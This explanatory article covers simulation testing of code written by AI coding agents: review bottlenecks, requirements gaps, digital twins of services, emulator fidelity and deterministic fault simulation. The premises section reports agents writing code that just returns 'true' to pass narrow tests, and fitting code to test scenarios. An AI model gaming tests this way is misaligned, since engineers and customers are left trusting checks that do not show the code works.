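# Simulation testing of software written by AI coding agents

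## What simulation testing of agent-written code is, and the argument for it

Simulation testing means running software in a simulator, a program that imitates part of the software's surroundings, and observing what the software does. The simulator may stand in for a bank's payment system, a failing disk, a slow network or a road with other cars. Engineers used the method long before AI wrote code, mostly where a live trial would cost too much or hurt someone. They now also use it to test the work of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise software over many steps with little human intervention. Some teams that rely on these agents no longer read all the code they release, and instead judge it by how it behaves in a simulator.

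### Why people stop reading every line

A coding agent starts from a written task and a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. It edits files, runs the result, reads the errors and tries again. *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (Willison, 2025) identifies the ability to run code and check it as the defining trait of tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. The agent often writes the tests too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that the agent then reports the change as ready based on checks it produced or adjusted itself.

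The older safeguard is the pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that pull requests worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. If a team's agents write *g* lines a day, its reviewers can read *c*, and every line must be reviewed, the team can merge at most *c* lines a day. When *g* is larger than *c*, the unread backlog grows by *g* − *c* lines a day, and better agents make it grow faster because they raise *g* without changing *c*.

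The effect appears in data on real teams. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare adopters of AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) traced the bottleneck to code review. Across 718 firms, adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% with no significant rise in finished work, while reviews took longer and reviewers sent more changes back.

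Human review still seems to work, though it has slowed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports on Chen and Stratton's study, which was revised in November 2026 with a new sample of 655 firms. Approval took 56.1% longer after adoption, while bug reports showed no significant change. Woodruff concludes that review is holding up under a heavy load, which seems the natural reading, though bug reports don't directly measure outages. Agent code is also not always worse than human code, change for change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests in popular repositories carry security smells (patterns that often signal a weakness) no more often than human ones. The problem is the volume of agent code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month in June 2026.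 It also cites telemetry from the analytics vendor Faros AI, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use.

Some people want to end human code review altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review of agent code gives little more than an appearance of assurance. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a standing rule at the access-management company StrongDM that no human may review code. Willison objects that a computer cannot be held accountable, so a person must still answer for what ships. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a related legal concern that faults at StrongDM are hard to trace to anyone, because no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica used in testing.

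One obvious option is to have another AI read the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Running the code provides a different kind of evidence, because how the program behaves when run does not depend on how convincing its code looks to a reader. Sion and April would therefore have people inspect the evidence about the code, along with a list of what that evidence must demonstrate. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the number of lines of code.

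### A payment service and five ways to check it

A small service that charges customers' cards must not charge a customer twice for the same order. The client, an app on the customer's phone, might send a request to pay €40. The service instructs a card processor to charge the card, and the processor takes the money, but the reply gets lost on the way back. The client waits, gets no reply and sends the request again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to the first request and repeats on each retry so that the service can recognise a request it has already handled.

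An agent has written this service. Engineers have several ways of checking it, and each brings something different into view.

| Method | What runs | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One small piece of the code, alone | Whether chosen inputs give the expected output, such as whether the lookup finds a stored key |
| Integration test | Several real parts joined together | Whether the parts work with each other, such as whether a key survives the trip into the database and back |
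| Simulation test | The whole service, with simulators in place of the client, network or processor | What the service does over a sequence of events that the tester controls, including a lost reply and a retry |
| Shadow running | The new service beside the old one, on copies of real requests | How its outputs compare with the old service's on real traffic; nobody acts on them |
| Formal proof | Nothing; a mathematical argument takes the place of a run | Whether a stated property holds in every case that the proof's model of the code covers |

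The methods overlap, and teams combine them. Unit tests take little effort but miss faults that need a particular order of events. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, mentions a fault at the monitoring company Datadog that lost data only when a disk write failed at a certain moment. Their simulation found the fault, which the paper says unit tests do not find. Shadow running uses real customer traffic, but nobody acts on the outputs, so a shadow payment service never receives the processor's reply to its own instructions. A proof covers every case, but only within its model. Simulation lacks a proof's completeness and shadow running's real traffic, but it lets the tester control events, such as by dropping the processor's reply at any point, as often as needed.

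Simulation testing of agent-written code tests the software an AI agent produces. That software may contain no AI, and it would need the same test if a person had written it. In a different practice with a similar name, researchers put an AI agent in a simulated workplace, with invented colleagues and files, to see whether the agent itself would deceive someone or misuse its access. The two practices can use some of the same equipment, such as a simulated chat service. Much of StrongDM's software has an AI agent inside it, as McCarthy notes, but a test of that software is still a test of a product and how it behaves for its users.

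### From the program to the world

A customer cares about money leaving a bank account, but the program's text does not mention bank accounts. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how to connect the two in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", published in January 1997. Zave says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when work on a system's requirements is complete. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout, condenses its definitions. A requirement describes how people would like the world to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes how the world is regardless of the machine. A specification also describes something people want, but in a form that a programmer can implement directly.

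Sion and April write these as R for the requirement, S for the specification and W for the assumptions about the environment, and add P for the program. For the payment service:

- R: no customer pays twice for one order.
- S: the service sends the processor at most one charge instruction for each key.
- W: every retry of an order carries the key of the first attempt, and the processor takes money at most once per instruction.
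- P: the code the agent wrote.

Correct development then needs two conditions:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

In words, the specification (S) and the assumptions (W) together imply the requirement, and the program satisfies the specification. Each order has one key (by W), each key leads to at most one instruction (by S), and each instruction takes money at most once (by W), so no customer pays twice for the same order. Two of these three steps depend on W, which the programmer does not control.

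Sion and April use this scheme to separate four gaps between what people want and what happens in production, meaning real use.

The requirement gap lies between R and S. Suppose the specification limits each key to one login session. After the timeout, the app logs in again and resends the request with the same key, but the session is new, so the service sends a second instruction. S and W no longer imply R, and testing the program against S will never expose this fault because the program does exactly what S asks. The mistake is easy to make, and Sion and April had to revise the specification of their own experimental payment service to state that keys belong to the user and not to the session. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives three possible repairs when the implication fails: demand more of the system, establish more about its environment,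 or settle for a weaker requirement.

Even when the specification is sound, the code can violate it. This is the conformance gap, between S and P. For example, the agent's code might store the key only after the processor replies. If a retry arrives while the first request is still waiting, the code finds no key and sends a second instruction. Sion and April present an invented test report of this sort of failure, in which a payment request times out and is retried, leaving two stored transactions.

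Whether anyone notices depends on the tests. The evaluation gap lies between the tests the agent can see, T_v, and the specification they sample. If every visible test sends its retry after the first request has finished, the faulty code passes them all. Sion and April measure the gap with a second set of tests, T_h, which they derive from the same specification and keep from the agent:

Δ_eval = Pr[P passes T_v] − Pr[P passes T_h]

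If 95 of 100 agent-written programs passed the visible tests and 80 passed the hidden ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The gap was zero in the main part of the paper's experiment, where a strong agent worked from precise specifications and every program passed both sets of tests. It can widen when an agent keeps revising its code until the visible tests pass, since many programs pass a handful of tests without satisfying S.

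The model gap is the difference between W and production. Suppose the specification is right and the code has no faults, but the app crashes while it waits. After restarting, it no longer has the old key, so it makes a new one for the retry, and the customer pays twice. Both of Zave and Jackson's conditions still hold, but W's assumption that every retry carries the first key was false in production.

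Godfrey and colleagues illustrate the point with an aircraft that overran a runway. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected the wheels turning, on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn whenever it moves along a runway. The runway was wet, the wheels slid without turning, and the software blocked the pilot's command, as its specification required. They use the case to distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which requires observing the world.

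Sion and April think testing against S can close only the conformance gap. Hiding the tests from the agent closes the evaluation gap. For the other two gaps, they rely on a human who approves what the system must demonstrate and on evidence from production.

A simulator is, in effect, W written as a program. If the team builds its simulated client assuming that retries always repeat the key, the client will repeat the key in every run, and the double charge will not appear even in a million runs.

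### The argument for release on simulated evidence

Simulation testing has considerable practical advantages. McCarthy reports running thousands of scenarios an hour against simulated copies of outside services, including failures too dangerous to cause on the live services. Each scenario describes the starting conditions and events under which the code runs. Keles and colleagues add that a check, once written, applies to every later version of the code, whereas a careful reading covers only the change being read. This is especially useful when an agent produces dozens of versions in a day.

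But a release decision needs more than speed. It needs an inference from "harm was rare or absent in the simulated runs" to "harm will be rare in use", and that inference rests on four premises:

1. The simulator responds as the world does.
2. The scenarios represent use.
3. The oracle, whatever decides whether a run went well, recognises harm.
4. The agent did not fit the code to the test.

The first is false if the simulator differs from the real system in a way that changes what the code does or what results from it. For example, a simulated processor might reject a duplicate instruction that the real one would carry out, so the service would look safe only because the simulator rejected the duplicate. Differences that affect neither the code's behavior nor its results are harmless, so the simulator can be crude in most ways and still be useful.

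The second premise fails if customers meet a situation that no scenario contains, such as the app that restarts with a new key. It also fails if situations occur in the wrong proportions in the simulation, at least where the team wants to know how often harm will occur. For example, if one in a hundred simulated retries arrives while the first request is pending, but one in five real retries does on a busy evening, the simulated failure rate will be far too low.

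The third premise fails if the oracle passes a harmful run. An oracle that checks only the service's replies to the client could pass a run in which the client receives one "payment accepted" but the processor's ledger shows two charges. One that checks only for double charges would pass a service that never charges anybody. An oracle derived from a faulty specification has the same fault. False alarms are a different problem, because they delay good code but let no harm through.

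The fourth premise is false if the code passes because of some feature of the test that real use lacks. McCarthy's team saw agents write code that just returned "true", which passed narrow tests and did nothing else. In a subtler case, a payment service might handle duplicates correctly only for the card numbers in the scenarios. An agent can produce such code without intending to, by fixing each failing scenario in turn and stopping when the last one passes.

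## Simulated services and the measure of fidelity

The argument for release depends on the premise that the simulator responds as the world does. When the simulator imitates an online service, engineers can check this by sending the same requests to both and comparing the replies. How closely the replies match depends a good deal on how the simulator produces its own.

### Four ways to imitate a service

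The payment service can lose the card processor's reply, just as the app can lose the payment service's. It must then decide whether to send its charge instruction again. Suppose the processor is Stripe, a large payments company, and the service attaches an idempotency key of its own to every instruction. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* sets out the rules:

- If the service repeats an instruction with the same key within 24 hours, Stripe returns the stored result and does not charge again.
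- If the first instruction is still running, Stripe returns error 409. The service should wait and repeat the instruction with the same key, because a new key can start a second charge.
- After 24 hours Stripe may delete the key, and a repeated instruction can then charge the card again.

A fixed stub gives ready-made replies, so it reproduces none of this. Stripe publishes one, stripe-mock, which checks that each request has a valid address and plausible parameters and then returns sample data. Stripe calls the checks "far from exhaustive", and the stub stores nothing a caller creates.

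Recorded traffic is more realistic. According to an account published by AWS, the testing company Tusk records how real users interact with an application and replays those interactions against changed code. Replay becomes difficult when the new code behaves differently from the old code. For example, if the new code sends two charge instructions where the old code sent one, the recording contains no reply to the second.

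A stateful twin keeps records and works out each reply from them. PaperTiger, a twin of Stripe, also has a clock that testers can move forward, so they can test a month of subscription billing without waiting a month.

Finally, a language model can simulate the service by reading each request and writing a reply. This takes little programming and handles requests that nobody planned for, but the model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

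The table gives four mistakes an agent might make in the payment service, and whether each kind of simulator would reveal them.

| Mistake in the agent's code | Fixed stub | Recorded traffic | Stateful twin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the amount | Yes | Shows that the request changed | Yes, if it checks for an amount | Usually |
| Uses a new key after a lost reply | No, it keeps no ledger | Shows that the request changed, but not the double charge | Yes, the ledger has two charges | Only if the model keeps track of charges |
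| Treats error 409 as a failed payment and starts again with a new key | No | Only if the recording contains a 409 | Only if it can leave an instruction unfinished | Only if the model plays a busy processor |
| Repeats an instruction two days later | No | Only if the recording contains such a case | Only if its keys expire | Only if the model applies the time limit |

### StrongDM's twins

StrongDM built the best-known twins of this kind. Its *Digital Twin Universe* describes copies of Okta (which manages logins), Jira (which tracks tasks), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the software under test managed people's permissions across connected services, and he found this a surprising choice for unreviewed code. A fault in such software could leave a former employee with access to company files.

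When Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025, three months after it formed, it already had working twins of about half a dozen services. As Willison understood the method, the team gave a coding agent the full public documentation of a service's API (the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs), and the agent wrote an imitation of the service as a single self-contained program. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, added that the team used popular client libraries, which are ready-made code for calling a service, as targets. The aim was for every one of them to work with the twin exactly as with the original.

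StrongDM says it built the twins from API contracts and observed edge cases, then compared them with the live services "until we stop finding behavioral differences". The twins have no usage limits or abuse detection and cost nothing per request, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy argues that engineers could always have built such copies, but that nobody would have approved the cost before coding agents.

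Neither StrongDM's page nor McCarthy's essay gives a figure for how often the twins agreed with the live services, or for how many faults the twins missed that then reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how good the twins were. The identity-security company Delinea later completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Delinea Acquires StrongDM to Fortify AI Agent Security with Continuous Authorization*.

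Others now sell twins. WonderTwin offers copies of more than 14 services and says an agent can generate most of them in two to four hours. LocalStack, which makes a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, bought the company in September 2026 (Vizard, 2026, *LocalStack Acquires WonderTwin AI to Gain SaaS App Emulation Platform*).

Microsoft's Amplifier project uses the name "Digital Twin Universe" for something else, an isolated machine on which an agent installs software as a new user would (Koleczek, 2026, *Digital Twin Universe*). The machine passes real credentials through to outside services, and simulated versions of Slack and Microsoft 365 were only planned as of March 2026.

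### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the service it replaces. A simulator is valid for a particular question if it is faithful enough, in the respects that matter, to answer that question.

A cloud storage service keeps copies of data so that the data survive a machine failure. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) note in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* that a lookup table in one computer's memory can stand in for such a service. The table is a crude copy because it loses everything when the computer restarts, but it is enough to test whether the payment service stores each key and finds it again on a retry. It can't be used to test whether keys survive a power cut.

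Azurite, Microsoft's official emulator (the usual word for a twin of a cloud service) for its Azure storage services, is at the other extreme, with about 2.6 million lines of code. When a program requests the deletion of a container, which holds stored files, Azure replies at once and finishes the deletion later, whereas Azurite finishes the deletion before it replies. A test in the open-source project DurableTask deletes a container and creates it again under the same name. The test always passes on Azurite but fails on Azure, because Azure is still deleting the old container. Azurite's other detail doesn't help, because the test depends on when the deletion finishes.

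Mazhar and colleagues compared two widely used emulators, Azurite and LocalStack, with the real services and found differences in 94 of 255 operations (37%). The emulators' makers listed 37 of those 94 as fully supported. An overall percentage is a poor guide to how any one program will be affected. Only 2 of the 18 operations in Azure's queue service differed, yet a project called Alpakka got different results in all nine of its tests that used the queue. Streamstone, which uses Azure's table service, got a different result in one test out of 75.

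It also matters whether an emulator's errors fail correct code or pass faulty code. Counted by operation, 45 of the 98 differences raised false alarms, 35 let faulty code pass, and 18 gave misleading error messages. In the test suites of ten real projects, however, 100 tests gave different results on the emulator and the real service, and 96 of those passed only on the emulator. One project supplied 79 of the 100, so the exact share isn't reliable. The imbalance probably arises because nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators. Their developers notice and fix whatever fails there, so the mistaken passes remain. A coding agent that revises its work until the twin accepts it would filter out false alarms in the same way, but faster.

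### Comparing a twin with the live service

These numbers come from differential testing, which means giving two systems the same input and looking for differences. A test of a Stripe twin could go as follows.

1. Open a fresh account on each side, with the same starting data.
2. Choose a sequence of requests. One might charge €40 with key A, ignore the reply, charge €40 again with key A, and then cancel the payment. Mazhar and colleagues generate sequences automatically, working out which requests need an identifier that an earlier reply supplied.
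3. Send the sequence to both sides, using each side's own identifiers.
4. Normalise the results. Stripe and the twin will give the same payment different identifiers, so the tester renames both "payment 1". Times become intervals since the start of the run.
5. Compare the replies, including error codes. Mazhar and colleagues abandon a sequence at the first difference.
6. Compare the later state, for example by asking both sides to list all charges.
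7. Trace each difference to its cause, correct the twin, and keep the sequence for future runs.

If *N* stands for normalisation and *s* for a sequence, the twin agrees with the live service on *s* when

*N*(twin(*s*)) = *N*(live(*s*))

where each side of the equation covers both the replies and the later state.

Mazhar and colleagues found seven differences that testers could catch only by comparing later state, a step they might be tempted to skip because it takes separate checks for each service. When a program sent a request to restore a deleted container, Azure and Azurite gave the same reply, but Azure restored the container and Azurite made a new, empty one. A twin of Stripe could similarly return the stored "paid" result for a repeated instruction while adding a second charge to its ledger.

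Normalisation has to remove differences that don't matter without hiding those that do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had to correct three automatic checks that compared an identifier each program could choose freely. But a tester who strips out all times will never notice that the twin keeps its keys forever.

The live service may also respond differently to the same sequence. After a request to delete a container, Azure sometimes reports success for the next operation and sometimes an error, depending on how far the deletion has progressed. Testers need to repeat such sequences because one matching run could be luck, and the twin should be able to give every response that the real service gives.

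### Stopping when no differences remain

StrongDM's stopping rule is only as reliable as the sequences its team tried, which the company has not published. *Building a Stripe Emulator with AI Coding Agents* documents a smaller project more fully. In that project, an agent split 11 pages of Stripe's documentation into 1,891 sentences, selected 577 as relevant, and wrote a 452-line twin. It also generated 250 test cases of two to five steps each, to run against both the twin and Stripe.

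The comparison found a real mistake. When a business reserves an amount on a card and collects only part of it, Stripe can keep the rest open for later collection, but the twin treated the payment as finished. The agent corrected this, and all 250 cases then passed on both the twin and Stripe, which made the twin complete by StrongDM's rule.

Yet the list of cases has gaps that matter for the payment service. It includes repeated requests with the same key, but has no category for repeats sent while the first request is still running or after the key has expired. Both can end in a double charge. The twin accepts eight kinds of request, which makes 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five requests, before varying the amounts or timing. The tests checked only selected features of each reply, so other features could differ unnoticed. The "real" service in the comparison was Stripe's test mode,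 which moves no money and is itself a kind of simulator.

Testers can choose sequences of requests more effectively than by picking them at random. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe each cloud resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's possible states and the requests that move it between them. They group requests that the emulator handles alike and try examples from each group. A rule that the emulator lacks altogether produces no group, so they search for missing rules separately. They don't promise completeness, because the number of programs they could compare is unlimited.

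Some sequences are hard to try on a live service. For failures too dangerous to cause on the real services, StrongDM's team presumably had nothing to compare its twins with. For example, a Stripe customer can't make Stripe fail halfway through a charge, so a twin's author has to rely on Stripe's documentation for what happens next. According to Stripe, the charge may or may not have gone through after an internal error, and repeating the request with the same key returns the same stored error. Engineers therefore can't easily check a twin's accuracy in some of the situations where they most need it.

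Comparing a simulated storage service with the real one can be inexpensive. Mazhar and colleagues ran 189 tests from one project 500 times against Azure for a total of $74.50.

Stripe promises to keep an idempotency key for at least 24 hours, but Stripe's *Idempotent requests* does not specify when the key will be deleted. If a tester finds the key still there after 25 hours, a twin that copies this observation will hide a fault that appears when Stripe deletes the key sooner. The twin should instead delete the key at 24 hours in some runs and keep it longer in others, because Stripe's promise allows both.

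An accurate twin can become wrong when the vendor changes the service. Version 2 of Stripe's API uses a 30-day window and different rules for repeated requests, so a twin of version 1 is wrong once the team upgrades. LocalStack's developers check every week for changes in Amazon's published specifications, and WonderTwin sells monitoring that tests its twins against each new release of a vendor's client library. These checks catch changes that a vendor publishes in machine-readable form. They could miss a change to Azure's slow deletion, which was never in such a specification. The dependable remedy is to rerun the comparison with the real service on a schedule. PaperTiger's developers have made that easier by writing a single test suite that runs against both their twin and Stripe.

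Even an up-to-date comparison may use the wrong settings. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2025) gives a default key lifetime of 24 hours in both the test and production environments, but customers can ask for a different lifetime in production. A twin that matched the test environment exactly would be wrong for a customer whose production lifetime was different.

### One misreading in both the twin and the code

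If one agent writes both the twin and the code, it may put the same misreading into both. Suppose the agent takes Stripe's error 409 to mean that Stripe has abandoned the first instruction. It writes a twin that abandons the instruction when it returns 409, and a payment service that responds to 409 by starting again with a new key. The customer pays once in every run against the twin. At Stripe, the first instruction is still running, so the customer can pay twice. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two parts intended as checks on each other share the same mistake.

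Agents misread documentation, or at least did recently. Bhatnagar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write an emulator of Amazon's cloud from its documentation. The emulator matched the real service on 3 of 12 test sequences. In one mismatch, it returned success instead of an error when asked to start a machine that was already running. When the same model had to express the rules as state machines, its emulator matched on 11 of 12. Newer models would presumably do better in both conditions, and the experiment was small.

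Li and colleagues' results suggest that having a different model write the twin may not help when both models work from the same document. They had 14 models from several companies write DNS resolvers, programs that look up the network address behind a name such as example.com. The written specification left out a known defence against forged replies, in which the resolver randomly mixes capital and small letters in its question and rejects any reply with a different pattern. All 42 programs lacked the defence, although 13 of the 14 models named it when asked what a resolver needs. After the researchers added one paragraph to the specification, the attack succeeded against 13 of 38 programs instead of all 42.

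Comparing the twin with the live service exposes a misreading shared by the twin and the code, whoever wrote the twin, but only in the behavior that someone compares. The Stripe project caught its mistake about partial payments this way. Its 250 cases would have missed the misreading of error 409, because no category of case has two instructions with the same key running at once.

StrongDM's use of client libraries provides some independent evidence, since the agent did not write them. The libraries are probably better at exposing badly formed replies than wrong behaviour. A library that expects a 409 in a certain format will also work with a twin that returns the 409 in that format but then abandons the first instruction.

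An emulator also has to be compared with the real service, not with another emulator. The developer of robotocore, an agent-built emulator of Amazon's cloud, set the agent the goal of matching LocalStack's features. But an exact copy of LocalStack would also copy its faults. For example, Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that LocalStack let users delete a virtual network that still had an internet gateway attached, a request that Amazon refuses.

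### Language models as services and as users

A language model that plays a service may not stick to the service's rules. Li and colleagues' study is relevant here, though they designed it to test whether a model that plays a piece of network software in conversation behaves like the program the same model would write. They gave 15 models the same documents for both roles and used the same attacks on the model playing the software and on the program it wrote.

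On DNS, the conversations flagged 14 of the 17 cases in which a model's program was vulnerable, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 98 safe cases. That is respectable for a quick first check, but the individual errors matter more for a twin. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing a resolver, could see the identifier of its own query and still accepted a forged reply with the wrong one, although the program it wrote compared the identifiers every time. A model playing Stripe could similarly see that a key had been used and still charge the card again, which would produce a false alarm.

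The opposite error, in which a model playing a service follows the specification more closely than the real software does, would be worse in a twin, because code that relies on the stricter behavior will pass the test and fail in use. The specification set an upper limit on how long a resolver may store an answer. In conversation, 14 of the 15 models handled this limit correctly, but seven models wrote programs that ignored it.

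Speed and repeatability also count against the method. On DNS, the three repetitions of a conversation gave the same verdict about 88% of the time. A typical case took 20 seconds and cost $0.11, while the 452-line Stripe twin ran all 250 of its cases in 8.4 seconds. A language model seems most useful for exploring a service before anyone has built a twin, or for suggesting requests the twin should handle.

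Models can also simulate customers. The evidence here is thinner, but Li and colleagues cite a study in which simulated users matched real people on only 6–8% of the measured dimensions of style. In Willison's screenshot of StrongDM's Slack twin, for example, about nine simulated employees introduce themselves in the same wording. This uniformity hardly matters when testing whether a new employee gets access to the right folders, but it matters much more when the software has to understand what people type, because real employees will ask for access in ways that no simulated employee did.

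## Deterministic simulation of time, ordering and faults

Testing against a twin that reproduces every reply of an outside service can still miss faults that depend on timing. For example, a retry may arrive just before the code stores its key, or the power may fail just after the payment processor takes the money. Engineers look for these faults by simulating the clock, the network, the disk and the order in which parts of a program run. They call this deterministic simulation testing when one starting number, the seed, reproduces the whole run.

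### Why ordinary tests miss timing faults

A service that handles many requests at once splits its work into threads, and the computer interleaves their steps in an order that varies from run to run. Suppose the agent's payment service looks up a request's key and, if it finds nothing, stores the key a few steps later. The app sends the same request twice in quick succession, and two threads handle a copy each. The customer pays once if one thread stores the key before the other looks for it, but if both look before either has stored it, both send a charge instruction and the customer pays twice. The time between the lookup and the store may be only microseconds, so a test that sends two requests will nearly always produce the harmless order.

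A program's steps can run in too many orders to try them all. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) estimates that a program with *n* threads and *k* steps has about *n*^*k* possible orders. For 3 threads and 1,000 steps, that number has 478 digits. Many teams instead run the program under heavy load for days and hope that a bad order turns up. Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs this way a million times, and in three of them the bug never appeared.

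Timing faults are hard to reproduce. In *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?*, Alex Pshenichkin, an engineer at the testing company Antithesis, writes that such bugs can linger for years because engineers must work out when a bug happens before they can start to fix it. This is a particular problem for coding agents, which work by changing the code and rerunning the test. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, the next run will almost certainly pass even if the change didn't fix the fault.

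### One seed for the whole run

Most of the variation between runs comes from outside the program. It reads the time, waits for messages, uses a disk and leaves the operating system to choose which thread runs next. A deterministic simulator replaces all of these:

- The clock becomes a number that the simulator moves forward. A 30-second timeout needs no waiting, because the simulator can jump to the next event.
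- The network becomes a list of messages with delivery times, so the simulator can delay, reorder, duplicate or lose any of them.
- The disk becomes an area of memory in which writes can fail, arrive late or come back corrupted.
- The scheduler becomes a loop that runs one thread at a time.

FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes an early and influential example of deterministic simulation. FoundationDB is a distributed database, in which several machines share the data and the work. Its simulator runs the whole cluster in a single thread and simulates about ten seconds of operation in one second of real time.

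All random choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence.

1. Choose a seed and start the generator.
2. Set up the machines, the disks and the first requests.
3. List the events that could happen next, such as a message arriving or a thread continuing.
4. Draw a number to choose one of them, and move the clock to its time.
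5. Draw another number to decide whether to inject a fault, such as a crash or a failed disk write.
6. Run the code until it has to wait again.
7. Check the invariants, the statements that must hold at every moment. If one is false, stop and print the seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Anyone who starts the same code with the printed seed gets the same messages, the same faults and the same failure.

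The same code can run in simulation and in production with little change. In production, a program that uses *dst* (2026), a Go package, reads the real clock, takes random numbers from the operating system and has fault points that never fire. A test swaps in a simulated clock, a seeded random number generator and active fault points. Fault points mark places in the code where something unlikely could happen, and programmers call them Buggify after FoundationDB's version.

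Combinations of faults often reveal more than single faults. FoundationDB's engineers once competed to design the failure that found the hardest bugs, and the winner was "swizzle-clogging". The simulator picks a random group of machines, cuts their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and restores them one by one in a different random order. This presumably works because the machines lose and regain contact at different times, which leaves them with conflicting information about which others are running.

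Even a small source of uncontrolled randomness can make a simulation non-deterministic. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes a program that already ran on one thread with a simulated network when its developers noticed that the Rust language randomises its hash maps (a common kind of lookup table) to defend against attacks. They could control this in their own code, but less easily in the libraries they used. Running the same seed twice and comparing the logs is a simple way to detect such randomness.

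A seed also reproduces a run only for the same version of the code. An agent's edit may change the order in which the program draws random numbers, so that the old seed produces a different run. A pass on that seed is therefore weak evidence that the edit fixed the fault. It is safer to save the sequence of events that caused the failure as a separate test and also run many new seeds.

### A crash between the write and the acknowledgement

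Suppose the agent's payment service attaches a fresh key to each instruction that it sends to the card processor, and records a payment only after the processor replies. One seed produces this run:

| Simulated time | Event | Saved on disk | Processor's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The client asks the service to charge €40, with key A | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 ms | The service sends a charge instruction | Nothing | Nothing |
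| 220 ms | The processor takes the money and replies | Nothing | €40 |
| 250 ms | The service writes "A: paid", which the operating system accepts but still holds in memory | Nothing | €40 |
| 251 ms | The simulator cuts the power before the service acknowledges the payment | Nothing | €40 |
| 5,000 ms | The service restarts | Nothing | €40 |
| 10,000 ms | The client, which has had no reply, retries with key A | Nothing | €40 |
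| 10,020 ms | The service finds no record of A and sends a second instruction with a new key | Nothing | €40 |
| 10,220 ms | The processor takes the money again | Nothing | €40 and €40 |

The invariant that no order has two charges in the ledger is now false, so the simulator stops and prints the seed.

An agent that reads this log might make the service flush each record to disk before it continues. If the power then fails at 251 ms, the restarted service may find "A: paid" and answer the retry correctly. But if the power fails at 240 ms, after the processor's reply and before the write, the customer still pays twice. A better repair saves both keys to disk before sending the instruction and reuses the same processor key after a restart. A processor such as Stripe would then return its stored result instead of charging again.

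The client can't prevent the second charge by itself, because it doesn't know whether the service failed before or after the payment. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) calls this an indefinite error, meaning that the operation may have already happened, may happen later or may never happen.

The simulated disk must also distinguish a program crash from a power failure. If only the program crashes, the operating system still has the data and can finish writing it, but if the whole machine loses power, any data not yet on disk is lost. A simulator that saves every write at once would never produce the run in the table. Some real systems do acknowledge writes before they are on disk, either by mistake or as an accepted risk. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) reports that the durable storage in NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, by default forced data onto disk every two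 minutes instead of before each acknowledgement. NATS had documented this setting, but it meant that a single power failure, combined with paused programs or a broken network, could make NATS lose messages it had already acknowledged.

### Building the simulator in, or simulating the whole machine

FoundationDB's developers designed their database around simulation from the start. According to notes by tinfoil-knight on a 2014 talk about the project, for a couple of years there was only a simulation and no database. The team made a programming language, Flow, so that the same code could run in simulation and in production. The team runs tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimates that its simulations have totalled the equivalent of about a trillion hours of processor time. That figure is adjusted for how much more often things fail in the simulator than in reality, so it isn't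 a measured running time.

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, also has a simulator built in. According to Kingsbury, the simulator runs a whole cluster with simulated clocks, disks and network connections, and it corrupts data, loses messages and makes clocks disagree.

This approach requires the program and everything it depends on to use replaceable parts. Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing* calls it generally impractical for systems already in production. Antithesis sells the alternative, a deterministic hypervisor, which is a program that runs virtual computers and makes their behavior exactly repeatable. Ordinary software can run inside it without changes.

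The simulated clock was the hardest part to build. Even a simple instruction takes a varying amount of real time, so the hypervisor hides the real clock and calculates virtual time from what the software has done so far. The number of completed instructions is the obvious measure, and Intel processors can count them, but Pshenichkin found that the counter was wrong for about one instruction in a trillion and that the processor's alert at a chosen count arrived dozens of instructions late. The engineers had to work around both problems. In Brink's (2026) separate attempt to build such a hypervisor, much of the work also went into emulating time and stopping the machine at an exact instruction.

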